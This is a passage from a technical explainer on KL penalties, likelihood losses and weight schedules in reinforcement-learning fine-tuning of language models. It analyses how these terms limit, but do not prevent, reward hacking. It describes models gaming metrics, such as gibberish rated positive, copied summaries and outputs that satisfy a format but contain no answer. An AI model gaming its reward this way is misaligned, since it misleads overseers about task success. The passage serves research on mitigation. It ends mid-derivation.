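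In a second, less successful experiment, Jaques and colleagues trained a model to write molecules as strings of letters and rewarded it for several computed properties. The model could exploit this reward by writing the one-letter molecule "N" every time, or a long chain of carbon atoms, "CCCCC…". They added penalties for strings that were shorter, or had longer runs of carbon, than any in the training data. Even with these penalties and the KL penalty, the model favoured simple molecules with a lot of carbon. A score for solubility in oil versus water rose from 2.07 to 4.21, but an overall score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, although the reward included drug-likeness. The reference model already gives carbon a high probability, so writing more of it adds little to the KL penalty.

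*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) applied the same penalty to GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model. The rewards came from learned models, mostly of human preferences, so the results are evidence about the penalty but not about text metrics. In one test, the reward came from a classifier that recognises positive reviews. Without the penalty, the model answered every prompt shown with strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97 per cent positive.

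They also tried replacing the penalty with a bonus for *entropy*, which rewards spreading probability over many outputs, and again got gibberish. The KL divergence has two parts:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ −log π₀(y | x) ] − H(π)

where H(π) is the policy's entropy. An entropy bonus keeps only the second part, which doesn't involve the reference model at all. One version of Sequence Tutor did the opposite. It added log π₀ to the reward and had no entropy term, and listeners rated its melodies about as highly as the best ones from the full penalty. It seems to be the first part that keeps outputs natural, though this compares two very different tasks.

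A divergence penalty can keep text natural without making it good. In an experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, a coding error reversed the reward, but the penalty still kept the model's language natural. Human labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon produced only sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt. Without the penalty, a reversed reward would usually have produced gibberish.

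### Holding the divergence at a target

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose the divergence they wanted and let a controller adjust β during training:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

If the target is 6 nats and the policy has reached 9, the relative error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2 per cent. At that rate, β takes 35 updates to double. The targets were 10 nats for positive continuations and 6 nats for descriptive ones, or roughly 0.4 and 0.25 nats per token over the 24 tokens of each continuation. For summaries, β was fixed.

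A slow controller can react too late. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), a run with the controller began to lose reward halfway through training, because the policy had already moved far from the reference model and the penalty came to dominate the reward. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) reports using an adaptive controller but still discarding every run that ended above 20 nats, since large values tended to go with repetitive reward hacking. Both papers used learned rewards. Even a controller that holds its target perfectly controls only how far the policy moves, and the policy can move that far by writing better text or by gaming the metric.

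### The policy that the objective favours

For a given reference model, reward and β, the best possible policy has a simple formula. For one input x, define

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y | x) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z

Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels π₀:

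J = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when the policy equals π*. This policy weights each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes this as tilting the reference policy towards high-reward responses.

The formula implies that the odds between any two outputs under the best policy are their odds under the reference model multiplied by exp(difference in reward / β). In the earlier example, the model can write only a plain sentence (probability 0.9 under the reference model) or a string of keywords (0.1). If the keywords score 0.2 higher on ROUGE and β is 0.1, their odds grow by a factor of e², or 7.4, and the best policy writes them 45 per cent of the time, rather than every time as it would without the penalty.

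In practice, training may stop well short of the optimal policy. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for their sentiment reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training samples, their policies got clearly less reward than the optimum at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

### Reward as evidence

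Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, a starting belief about which texts are wanted. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior, the updated belief. Training with the KL penalty then amounts to variational inference, which finds the closest distribution to the posterior that a model can represent. In the last example, ROUGE provides evidence of 7.4 to 1 in favour of the keywords.

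β therefore controls how much a flawed metric can change the model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong penalty makes the update modest, while with a very weak one, training treats the evidence as certain. The formula doesn't check whether the evidence is good, so a keyword string with a ROUGE of 0.5 gets the same boost as a good summary with that score.

The penalty also preserves variety because, under the formula, two texts with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse* and point out that it would happen even if the reward were perfect.

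But the penalty never rules out a text completely. Language models give every possible text a positive probability, and multiplying that probability by exp(r/β) keeps it positive. If a gamed text scores well, the penalised objective makes it more common than it was in the reference model, and β only determines by how much. Ruling texts out requires a different kind of target. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a ban on swearing, which multiplies the reference model's probability by 0 for texts with a swear word and by 1 for all others.

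Reward training greatly amplified copying in Ziegler and colleagues' summariser. The share of summaries that copied the first three words of the news article rose from 10 to 78 per cent. A shift of that size requires a KL divergence of at least 1.25 nats, but at their β of 0.1 the penalty for 1.25 nats is only about an eighth of a standard deviation in reward. The resulting summaries consisted almost entirely of copied sentences, yet labellers preferred them to human-written ones for 84 per cent of articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers favoured copied text because it is quick to check for accuracy. Copying was also the model's easiest way to avoid false statements, so this isn't purely a case of gaming.

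Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian reading gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. They also note that it doesn't explain why, in experiments at Anthropic, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

### How it differs from a likelihood loss

A likelihood loss directly corrects the policy only after openings that occur in the reference texts, whereas the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy writes. A policy that ends its summaries in fragments is therefore penalised for each fragment that is unlikely under the reference model. But the penalty also requires developers to keep the reference model in memory and run it on every sample.

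The other main difference is that a likelihood loss does not distinguish a decent paraphrase from a string of keywords, while the KL penalty depends on how unlikely each output is under the reference model. If the policy gives a word a probability of 0.6, the log-ratio is 0.2 when the reference model gives it 0.5, and 13.3 when the reference model gives it one in a million.

Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

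The reference model's probabilities do not measure quality, though. The penalty may be almost zero for a false statement in ordinary prose and large for an original but apt phrase. It also preserves the reference model's faults. One version of Sequence Tutor still produced runs of repeated notes. Jaques and colleagues say this was probably because its policy mixed in the probabilities of the original model, which strongly favoured repetition. Unlike a likelihood loss on good human texts, a KL penalty towards the starting checkpoint cannot teach a model something that the checkpoint hadn't learned.

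### PPO's limit on each update

Ziegler and colleagues trained with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an algorithm that separately limits how fast the policy changes. PPO collects a batch of outputs and takes several gradient steps on it. For each token, it divides the new probability by the probability at the time of sampling and clips the ratio, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once the ratio has passed the limit in the direction the reward favours, moving the probability further brings no more gain on that batch.

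Clipping compares the policy with the one that generated the current batch, so the limit moves with the policy. A token whose probability rises by 20 per cent with every batch is 38 times as probable after 20 batches, even though no single batch's change exceeds the clipping range. The KL penalty compares the policy with the same frozen model throughout training, so it measures the total drift.

Many training recipes combine clipping with a KL penalty. The objective in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) clips the probability ratio between the current and previous policies and subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reference model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) also uses the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that generated the samples, leaving out badly scoring samples on which the two differ too much. This keeps updates stable but does not hold the policy near its starting point.

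### In the reward or in the loss

PPO traditionally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several answers to the same prompt and weights each one by how its reward compares with the others. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss instead, to keep it out of that comparison. The code estimates the KL divergence at each token, multiplies it by β and differentiates it along with the rest of the loss. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as GRPO's standard form, though other versions exist.

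The two placements look equivalent, but they give different gradients. If K is an estimate of the KL divergence from one sample, the gradient of its average is

∇E[K] = E[ ∇K ] + E[ K ∇log π(y | x) ]

The first term comes from the change in the estimate itself, and the second from the change in which texts the policy writes. Putting K in the loss gives only the first term, because automatic differentiation ignores the sampling, while putting K in the reward gives only the second. Tang and Munos showed in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) that differentiating a KL estimate as a loss usually gives the wrong gradient, so training doesn't enforce the intended penalty.

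How wrong it is depends on the estimator. Write q for the reference model's probability of the sampled token divided by the policy's. The three common estimators are

K1 = −log q

K2 = ½ (log q)²

K3 = q − 1 − log q

K1 is the plain log-ratio. K1 and K3 both average to the exact KL divergence, and K2 comes close when the two models are similar. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that GRPO uses K3 because it varies less than K1 and is never negative.

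In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested K1 and K3 in both placements. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems, using a program to check the final answers. The table below lists their results beside the weights each combination gives to "mat" (probability 0.6 under the policy and 0.01 under the reference model) and "sat" (0.1 and 0.5). A positive weight lowers the token's probability and a negative one raises it.

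| Estimator and placement | Weight on "mat" | Weight on "sat" | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward (correct) | 4.09 | −1.61 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 1.00 | 1.00 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | 3.11 | 2.39 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | 0.98 | −4.00 | Stable |
| K2 in the loss | 4.09 | −1.61 | Not tested |

Putting the K1 estimator in the loss gives every token the same weight. The resulting gradient averages to zero, so K1 adds noise to training but no KL penalty. Putting K3 in the reward pushes the probability of "sat" down, even though the policy already writes it less often than the reference model does.

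Using K3 in the loss moves both tokens' probabilities in the right direction, but by the wrong amounts. Shah and colleagues show that its average gradient at each token is that of KL(π₀ ‖ π), the direction of KL that a likelihood loss uses. GRPO's penalty is therefore a kind of hybrid. It is computed on the policy's own text, as a KL penalty should be, but at each token it acts like a likelihood loss on tokens drawn from the reference model.

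This matters for metric gaming because, with K3 in the loss, the weight on an overused token can never exceed 1. If the reference model gave "mat" a probability of one in a million, the correct weight would be 13.3, but GRPO's would still be about 1. A penalty in the loss also affects only the token where it is computed, whereas a penalty in the reward discourages the earlier tokens that led there. If the first word commits the policy to a gamed summary, the divergence in the rest of the summary counts against that word only when the penalty is in the reward.

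None of these papers compares the placements on how well they limit gaming. Shah and colleagues measured accuracy and found that K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss on every task, though the size of the advantage varied with the model and task. At β = 0.05, Qwen's relative gain was 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on college science questions, which were outside its training. Llama's was 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on science.

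Some of this advantage may come from the strength of the penalty rather than the bias. Raising β lowered accuracy with both methods, and in a separate experiment on code, training without any penalty worked best. If K3 in the loss constrains the policy more at the same β, that alone would lower its score. Shah and colleagues also measured KL(π₀ ‖ π) and entropy during training, and neither explained the difference. Adding K3 to both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, and this also beat K3 in the loss alone at the same β, which is some evidence against penalty strength as the explanation.

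Large training runs often use samples from a slightly older version of the policy, and then none of the four combinations gives the correct gradient. In that setting, Shah and colleagues again found that K1 in the reward gave better final models than K3 in the loss. Both kept training stable where runs without a penalty became unstable.

There are several ways to repair the loss version. *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies K3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that wrote the sample. When the two policies are identical, this ratio is 1, so the estimate doesn't change, but the ratio's derivative adds the value of K3 to each weight. This gives the correct weights for that position, 0.98 + 3.11 = 4.09 on "mat" and −4.00 + 2.39 = −1.61 on "sat". The DeepSeek team made the change because plain K3 puts very large weights on tokens that are far less likely under the policy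 than under the reference model, and these had made their training unstable. Shah and colleagues saw no such instability, perhaps because their runs were much smaller.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that K2 in the loss also gives the correct weight at each token when the samples come from the current policy. Experiments with diffusion language models, which fill in a text in several passes instead of writing it from left to right, give some support for using K2. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), a model trained on Sudoku collapsed to a score of zero with K1, but trained steadily and reached the highest reward with K2.

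The simplest fix is to move K1 back into the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical training guide, recommends doing so until software libraries adopt the corrected K3. It cites a large advantage on tasks outside the training domain, though in Shah and colleagues' main experiments Qwen showed this advantage but Llama did not. The guide also advises developers to report the estimator and placement with their results, because depending on these choices, the same β can produce a strong penalty, a weak one or, with K1 in the loss, none.

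## Choosing the weight

If the weight on an anchor is too low, the policy can still game the metric, and if it is too high, the policy hardly learns from the reward. A simplified case gives exact answers for both anchors, and experiments with real models give some idea of how far to trust those answers.

### Two possible outputs

In a hypothetical example, the policy can respond to an input with either a good output or a gamed one, and the gamed one scores Δ = 0.1 higher on the metric. If the policy writes the gamed output with probability q, its expected reward is qΔ plus a constant. Without an anchor, expected reward is highest at q = 1.

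For the likelihood loss, suppose that people always write the good output. The loss is then −ln(1 − q), and the mixed objective, leaving out the constant, is

J = qΔ + w ln(1 − q)

Its derivative with respect to q is Δ − w/(1 − q). The gain from gaming a little more often is always Δ. The cost in likelihood starts at w when q is 0 and grows without limit as q approaches 1. The two balance when 1 − q = w/Δ, so the gamed share at the optimum is

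q = 1 − w/Δ

If w is at least Δ, the penalty outweighs the gain from the start, so the best policy never produces the gamed output.

For the KL penalty, suppose that the reference model writes the gamed output with probability q₀. The general formula for the best policy then gives the odds of the gamed output as

q/(1 − q) = [ q₀/(1 − q₀) ] × exp(Δ/β)

The table gives the gamed share at the optimum for both anchors, with q₀ set to one in a million. Both weights are in units of reward per nat, so equal weights impose the same penalty per nat.

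| Weight (w or β) | Gamed share, likelihood loss | Gamed share, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.0003% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 0.0007% |
| 0.02 | 80% | 0.015% |
| 0.017 | 83% | 0.036% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 2.2% |
| 0.007 | 93% | 62% |
| 0.005 | 95% | 99.8% |

With the likelihood loss, the gamed share rises in a straight line as w falls. With the KL penalty, it stays near zero for most of the range and then shoots up. This happens because β sits inside an exponent. Halving β squares the factor exp(Δ/β), so going from 0.01 to 0.005 raises it from 22,000 to 485 million. The factor has to reach about a million before the gamed output is as common as the good one, which happens at

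β = Δ / ln(1/q₀) = 0.1/13.8 = 0.0072

Around this point, halving β from 0.0108 to 0.0054 raises the gamed share from 1 to 99 per cent. A developer who tries values of β a factor of ten apart can miss the whole transition.

The switching point is proportional to Δ but depends only on the logarithm of q₀, so a reference model that almost never games the metric helps surprisingly little. Doubling the gamed output's extra score doubles the β the developer needs. If the gamed output is a billion times rarer under the reference model, with q₀ at 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻³, the switching point falls only from 0.0145 to 0.0036.

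A low starting probability q₀ for an exploit doesn't help with the likelihood loss, because q₀ does not appear in that formula. At a weight of 0.05, an exploit that starts in one in a million outputs stays below one in a hundred thousand with the KL penalty, but can grow to half of all outputs with the likelihood loss.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) reaches similar conclusions about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer. It analyses how training divides probability among solution strategies. A penalty on KL(π ‖ π₀) leads to a Gibbs distribution, another name for the exp(r/β) rule. A penalty on KL(π₀ ‖ π), the direction that the likelihood loss uses, is vulnerable to excessive rewards.

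*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the policy cannot collapse, because the KL-penalised optimum gives every output some probability. But that probability can be very small. In the two-output case with β = 0.005, it is only 0.2 per cent for the good output.

### What the calculation leaves out

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) uses a similar model of training, with a separate parameter for each kind of output. The paper lists factors the model ignores, including parameters shared between outputs, the finite size of training steps, clipping and the behaviour of the optimiser. The two-output case ignores all of these too.

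Shared parameters can make an anchor stronger than the formula suggests. At the likelihood weight Paulus and colleagues used, about 0.0016, an exploit that raises reward by only 0.02 should make up over 92 per cent of outputs. But their mixed model stayed readable, probably because of shared parameters, which the two-output case leaves out.

Sharing can also encourage gaming. Suppose a policy will write 100,000 samples during training and each has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a particular exploit. There is about a 90 per cent chance that the exploit never appears, in which case it can't be rewarded directly. But if milder versions of it are common and score slightly better than average, training makes them more frequent, and the full exploit may become more likely too.

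Developers also can't predict the course of training from the optimum alone. In the model from *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, which has no KL penalty, several kinds of correct answer earn the same reward, yet training ends with all the probability on whichever kind was most likely at the start. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to maximizing expected reward itself. A KL penalty counteracts that pressure without removing it, so developers have to tune its weight carefully.

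### Loosening the penalty on film reviews

In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022) tested several strengths of KL penalty. A small version of GPT-2 read up to 64 tokens of a film review and wrote the next 48, and the reward came from a learned sentiment classifier that scored how positive the continuation was. Because the reward was not a text metric, the results are only indirect evidence about text metrics.

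They trained with PPO and a controller that started β at 0.1 and adjusted it to move the divergence towards a target. The table gives averages over five random seeds. They measured naturalness by *perplexity*, which is lower when GPT-2 gives the text a higher probability. The last column is the number of different word pairs in the output divided by the total number of word pairs.

| Target KL per token | Sentiment (0 to 1) | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
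|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.489 | 32.2 | 0.294 |
| 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 0.297 |
| 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 0.286 |
| 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 0.278 |
| No penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 0.197 |

Loosening the penalty's target from the tightest setting to the loosest raised the sentiment reward by 0.06 and perplexity by 0.7. Removing the penalty raised them by another 0.24 and 8.1, so perplexity rose almost three times as much per unit of sentiment gained. The unpenalised model wrote stock phrases such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" regardless of what the review had said so far.

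It's hard to tell from these results whether the change is as sudden as in the two-output case, because they include no setting between a target of 0.1 nats per token and no limit. The 0.1 target allows about 5 nats over a whole continuation. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 10 nats over 24 tokens, about four times as loose per token, falls in this gap.

A β that works in one training setup may fail in another, because settings unrelated to the penalty can also have a large effect. Ramamurthy and colleagues normally discounted the reward, so early tokens got less credit for the final score. When they gave every token full credit, perplexity rose to 41.0, almost as high as without a penalty, while sentiment reached only 0.651.

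The choice of reference model also matters. Two of their other tasks, writing a sentence that contains given words and describing part of a table, used text metrics as rewards. When the reference was the raw pretrained model, which did these tasks badly, the policy learned to repeat parts of its input. Using a reference model first fine-tuned on human examples reduced this repetition. Raising β would not have helped, since it would only have pulled the policy closer to a bad model.

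### Lower β with rule-based checks

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) swept β with rule-based rewards in *Tülu 3*, a set of open models and training recipes from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained a language model separately on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths problems (MATH), and instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. A response earned 10 points if it passed the check and 0 if it failed, and lost 10 if it did not end properly. They tried β = 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 on each kind of prompt, and went down to 0.001 in further experiments on GSM8K.

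On all three tasks, training produced models that beat the starting model on the matching test. Lower β led to more divergence, as expected, but on the two maths tasks more divergence did not always bring more reward. Average scores across all evaluations, which also covered knowledge, coding and safety, typically fell as divergence grew. The one exception was the experiment on whether to add a learned reward model's scores to the rule-based reward, where the run with the most divergence had the highest average.

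Metric gaming explains only part of the fall in average scores. A maths answer that matches the correct number is usually a real success, so a model that improves at maths but gets worse at other tasks has probably forgotten some of its other skills. Results on instructions with constraints are better evidence of gaming, because a response can satisfy the constraint while ignoring the question. Lambert and colleagues report that, in the examples they show with β = 0.01, the model "does not output meaningful content".

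Lambert and colleagues' examples at β = 0.1 are mostly sensible. When told to give the length of a pen without using certain words, the model gives 14 to 15.5 cm. But when told to give the length in five paragraphs, it outputs only the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5" with dividers. They present this reply as a sample without overoptimisation, although it follows the format and contains no answer. A handful of examples can't show how often this happened at either setting, or whether the starting model did it too.

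A stronger penalty is not always safer. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared β = 0.001 with 0.04. The lower value did 0.7 to 2.4 points better on three of four measures and 0.6 points worse on the fourth. At 0.04, responses suddenly became long and often nonsensical for about 200 steps before returning to normal. The comparison is between single settings on one task, so the differences may reflect that run more than the effect of β.

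Adding a penalty late doesn't seem to avoid the trade-off. *ARMOR* (2026) continued training from the phase where overoptimisation begins and used the best policy so far as the reference model. The KL penalty was still not enough to keep training stable while letting the model improve further.

### How the reward's scale changes the weight

The *Tülu 3* values of β look larger than they are because a correct answer earned 10 points and not 1. If a developer multiplies the reward by c, the objective becomes

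E[ c r(y) ] − β KL = c ( E[ r(y) ] − (β/c) KL )

Multiplying the reward by a constant c has the same effect as dividing the KL weight β by c, because scaling the whole objective does not change which policy is best. The same goes for the likelihood-loss weight w. The final 8-billion-parameter *Tülu 3* model used β = 0.05 with a reward of 10 for a correct answer, which is equivalent to β = 0.005 with a reward of 1. If one library reports ROUGE as 0.369 and another reports it as 36.9, switching from the first to the second makes the KL penalty or likelihood loss a hundred times weaker relative to the reward, even though the configured weight is unchanged.

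In the two-output case, a one-in-a-million exploit that turns a certain failure into a pass gains 10 points, so the switching point is β = 10/13.8, or 0.72. This is seven times the largest β that Lambert and colleagues tried, so at the optimum such an exploit would have taken over at every setting in their sweep. If the penalty at β = 0.1 kept the model mostly coherent, it was probably because training stopped long before the optimum.

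Normalising the reward has a similar effect but is easier to miss, because the scale changes during training. The original form of GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards, but it does not normalise the KL penalty. Dividing the reward by σ is like multiplying the penalty's weight β by σ. For a pass-or-fail reward of 1 or 0, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers that pass. If that share rises from 50 to 99 per cent, σ falls from 0.5 to about 0.1, and the penalty becomes about five times weaker relative to the reward.

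Normalisation also removes information about how much an exploit gains. Suppose seven of eight answers get the same score and the eighth, a gamed one, scores Δ higher. The gamed answer is 7Δ/8 above the average and the standard deviation is √7Δ/8, so its normalised score is √7, or about 2.6, whether Δ is 0.1 or 0.001. A tiny advantage therefore gets the same push as a large one, whereas in the two-output case a small Δ was a reason not to worry. Real groups contain other differences in score, which soften this effect.

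The balance between the reward and the KL penalty also depends on whether normalisation comes before or after the penalty is subtracted. In their PPO training, Lambert and colleagues normalised after subtracting it, which rescales both by the same factor and leaves their balance unchanged. A reported β therefore means little unless the report also gives the size of the reward and any normalisation.

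### Weights that change during training

A controller that aims for a fixed divergence partly solves the problem of scale, because β rises if a larger reward pulls the policy too far. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) combines standardised rewards with such a controller. The controller multiplies β by 1.5 when the divergence is more than 20 per cent above a target of 0.03 and divides it by 1.5 when the divergence is more than 20 per cent below. β can rise from its minimum of 0.02 to its maximum of 0.15 in five updates, much faster than Ziegler and colleagues' controller allowed. Once β reaches the maximum, though, a strong enough reward can still pull the policy past the target.

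*Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, adjusts β to keep the divergence between 0.10 and 0.20 nats per token. Its controller, borrowed from engineering, uses the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. According to the paper, this settles faster and overshoots less than a controller that uses only the current error.

Other teams start with a strong penalty and weaken it on a schedule. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained Google's Gemma 4 E4B to turn questions into database queries, with β = 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and 0 after that. Accuracy was about 2 per cent better than with no penalty. The policy's entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20, compared with 0.10 without the penalty, so the model kept trying a wider range of answers. No run used a constant nonzero β, so the gain could come from having a penalty at all rather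 than from the schedule.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared a declining β with a fixed one, using a learned reward model. Dividing β by 2 in the second round of training, by 3 in the third, and so on gave notably better results than keeping it fixed. *KDRL* (2025) also got its best results from a steadily declining β, but its KL term pulls the policy towards a teacher model. The policy can learn new skills from that term, so the result may not apply to a penalty that only limits how far the policy changes.

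A schedule that reduces β to zero can keep the policy varied early on, but it leaves nothing to limit metric gaming that emerges later. In the two-output case, the optimum depends only on the final β.

*GuirlVG* (2025) instead adjusts the weight for each output. It trained a model to locate items on a computer screen and multiplied β by each output's reward as a fraction of the maximum, so that the penalty would grow with the reward. This beat the best fixed β by 1.8 per cent. But the fraction is never more than 1, so a gamed output with full marks gets the same penalty as it would with a fixed β, and lower-scoring outputs get a smaller one.

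### What to select on

Even an adaptive scheme requires someone to choose a target or a starting value. Developers usually train with several settings and keep the one that does best on a validation set (examples held back from training). Whether this limits gaming depends on what they measure on that set.

Suppose the weight is chosen by scoring held-back examples with the same metric that serves as the reward. In the two-output case with a likelihood loss, the extra reward at the optimum is qΔ = Δ − w, so the smallest w always looks best. With a KL penalty, the smallest β also looks best for any number of outputs, because the derivative of the expected reward under the best policy with respect to 1/β is the variance of the reward, which is never negative. Held-back examples reveal whether a model has memorised its training data, but not whether the metric is flawed, because the metric has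 the same flaw on new examples.

In Paulus and colleagues' experiment, selecting on ROUGE-L would have meant choosing the reward-only model, despite its poor readability. In practice, the smallest weight on the likelihood loss or KL penalty doesn't always give the best metric score, because these terms can also reduce instability or overfitting, as one probably did for Edunov and colleagues. But then the developer is choosing the weight that best prevents overfitting, which may not be the one that prevents gaming.

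In *RewardsOfSum*, Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2021) mixed a likelihood loss with a ROUGE-L reward and set the balance between them on validation data. They compared the resulting summarisers by ROUGE on nine datasets, and most scores rose. On CNN and Daily Mail articles with the full training data, all three versions of their method raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L by 0.2 to 0.3 points, but ROUGE-2 fell from 18.15 to between 17.74 and 17.91. These differences are small, and ROUGE scores alone can't show whether readers would have noticed any change.

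Human ratings can disagree with automatic metrics even when the models are carefully selected. Ramamurthy and colleagues compared the models with the best validation results, according to a workshop version of their paper. Across the full paper's five tasks with human ratings, automatic metrics favoured adding PPO to supervised training, but people rated the supervised model higher on two. Ramamurthy and colleagues suggest that the metrics may have missed some reward hacking that the raters caught.

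Rating every candidate by hand is expensive, though perhaps less so than it sounds. With 100 articles and five raters per summary, as in Paulus and colleagues' study, a sweep over six weights takes 3,000 ratings for each question asked. A cheaper option is to select on automatic measures that the reward doesn't include. Ramamurthy and colleagues' perplexity scores, for example, would have immediately exposed the model trained without a penalty. The developer still has to judge how much perplexity to accept for a given gain in sentiment.

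Lambert and colleagues selected models using a broad set of development tests. They checked the model every 40 to 100 steps, kept the best checkpoint, and in their final runs always stopped before the end of training. Early stopping also limits divergence, so the choice of checkpoint has some of the same effect as β. They set aside a second group of tests and did not look at those scores during development, so they could later measure how much their choices had overfitted the first group.

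## Why these penalties delay gaming and do not prevent it

With a well-chosen weight and early stopping, a likelihood loss or KL penalty can limit metric gaming for a whole training run, but it doesn't remove the incentive to game. Both terms limit how far the policy moves, but neither measures whether a high-scoring text is good. Training will therefore still tend to push the policy towards gamed texts whenever the extra reward exceeds the added loss or penalty.

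### How much a given divergence allows

For a reward between 0 and 1, such as ROUGE or a pass-or-fail check, the KL divergence limits how much reward the policy can gain over the reference model. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies

| E_π[r] − E_π₀[r] | ≤ √( KL(π ‖ π₀) / 2 )

At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the policy's average reward can differ from the reference model's by at most 0.1. At 2 nats the limit is 1, which is the whole range of the reward, so the inequality no longer restricts the difference at or above that divergence.

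The same limit holds for any other quantity between 0 and 1, including the share of gamed outputs and true quality on a 0-to-1 scale. A policy that stays within 0.02 nats of the reference model therefore can't be much better or much worse than that model.

Pinsker's inequality is almost exact for common behaviour. Raising the share of some kind of output from 50 to 60 per cent takes a divergence of 0.02 nats. For rare behaviour it is too pessimistic, and there is a sharper limit. If the reference model writes gamed outputs with probability p and the policy writes them with probability q, the divergence is at least

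q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[ (1 − q)/(1 − p) ]

Solving this for q gives the largest share of gamed outputs that a given divergence allows. The columns show how often the reference model writes such outputs:

| KL divergence | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 3.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 nats | 22% | 8.6% | 5.1% |
| 2 nats | 58% | 28% | 18% |
| 5 nats | 100% | 62% | 41% |
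| 10 nats | 100% | 100% | 76% |

These are worst cases, in which all of the policy's divergence from the reference model comes from gaming. But the divergences involved are small by the standards of real training. When q is 1, the formula reduces to ln(1/p), so a policy that always produces an output to which the reference model gives probability 1 in 10,000 has a divergence of only 9.2 nats, or 0.17 nats per token over a 53-token summary. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 10 nats per continuation would let a policy always write something that the reference model writes once in 22,000 attempts.

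### When the reward outweighs the penalty

The KL penalty for any particular exploit has a maximum, however much reward the exploit brings. A model that always writes an output the reference model produces once in 10,000 samples incurs a penalty of 9.2β, which is 0.46 at β = 0.05. If the exploit turns a certain fail (0) into a pass (1), the gain in reward is more than twice the penalty. If a pass is worth 10 points, as in *Tülu 3*, the gain is more than 20 times the penalty.

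Occasional gaming becomes worthwhile at a much smaller reward advantage than constant gaming, because the KL divergence is almost flat near zero. Raising an output's probability from its reference value p to p + δ adds about δ²/(2p(1 − p)) nats of divergence when δ is small, while the gain in reward is proportional to δ. In the earlier example, the reference model writes a keyword string 10 per cent of the time, the string scores 0.2 higher than the plain sentence, and β is 0.1. Going from 10 to 11 per cent adds 0.002 to the average reward and about 0.00005 to the penalty. No finite β holds the policy exactly at the reference model if some outputs score higher than others. The policy moves until another small shift would add as much to the penalty as to the reward, as in the two-output calculation.

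Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out what a fixed β guarantees. They assume idealised training, with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, so that the penalised objective never falls. Training starts at the reference model, where the penalty is zero. From then on, the gain in reward must at least cover the penalty, which means that β KL is never larger than the gain. For a pass-or-fail reward and a reference model that passes with probability p₀, this gives

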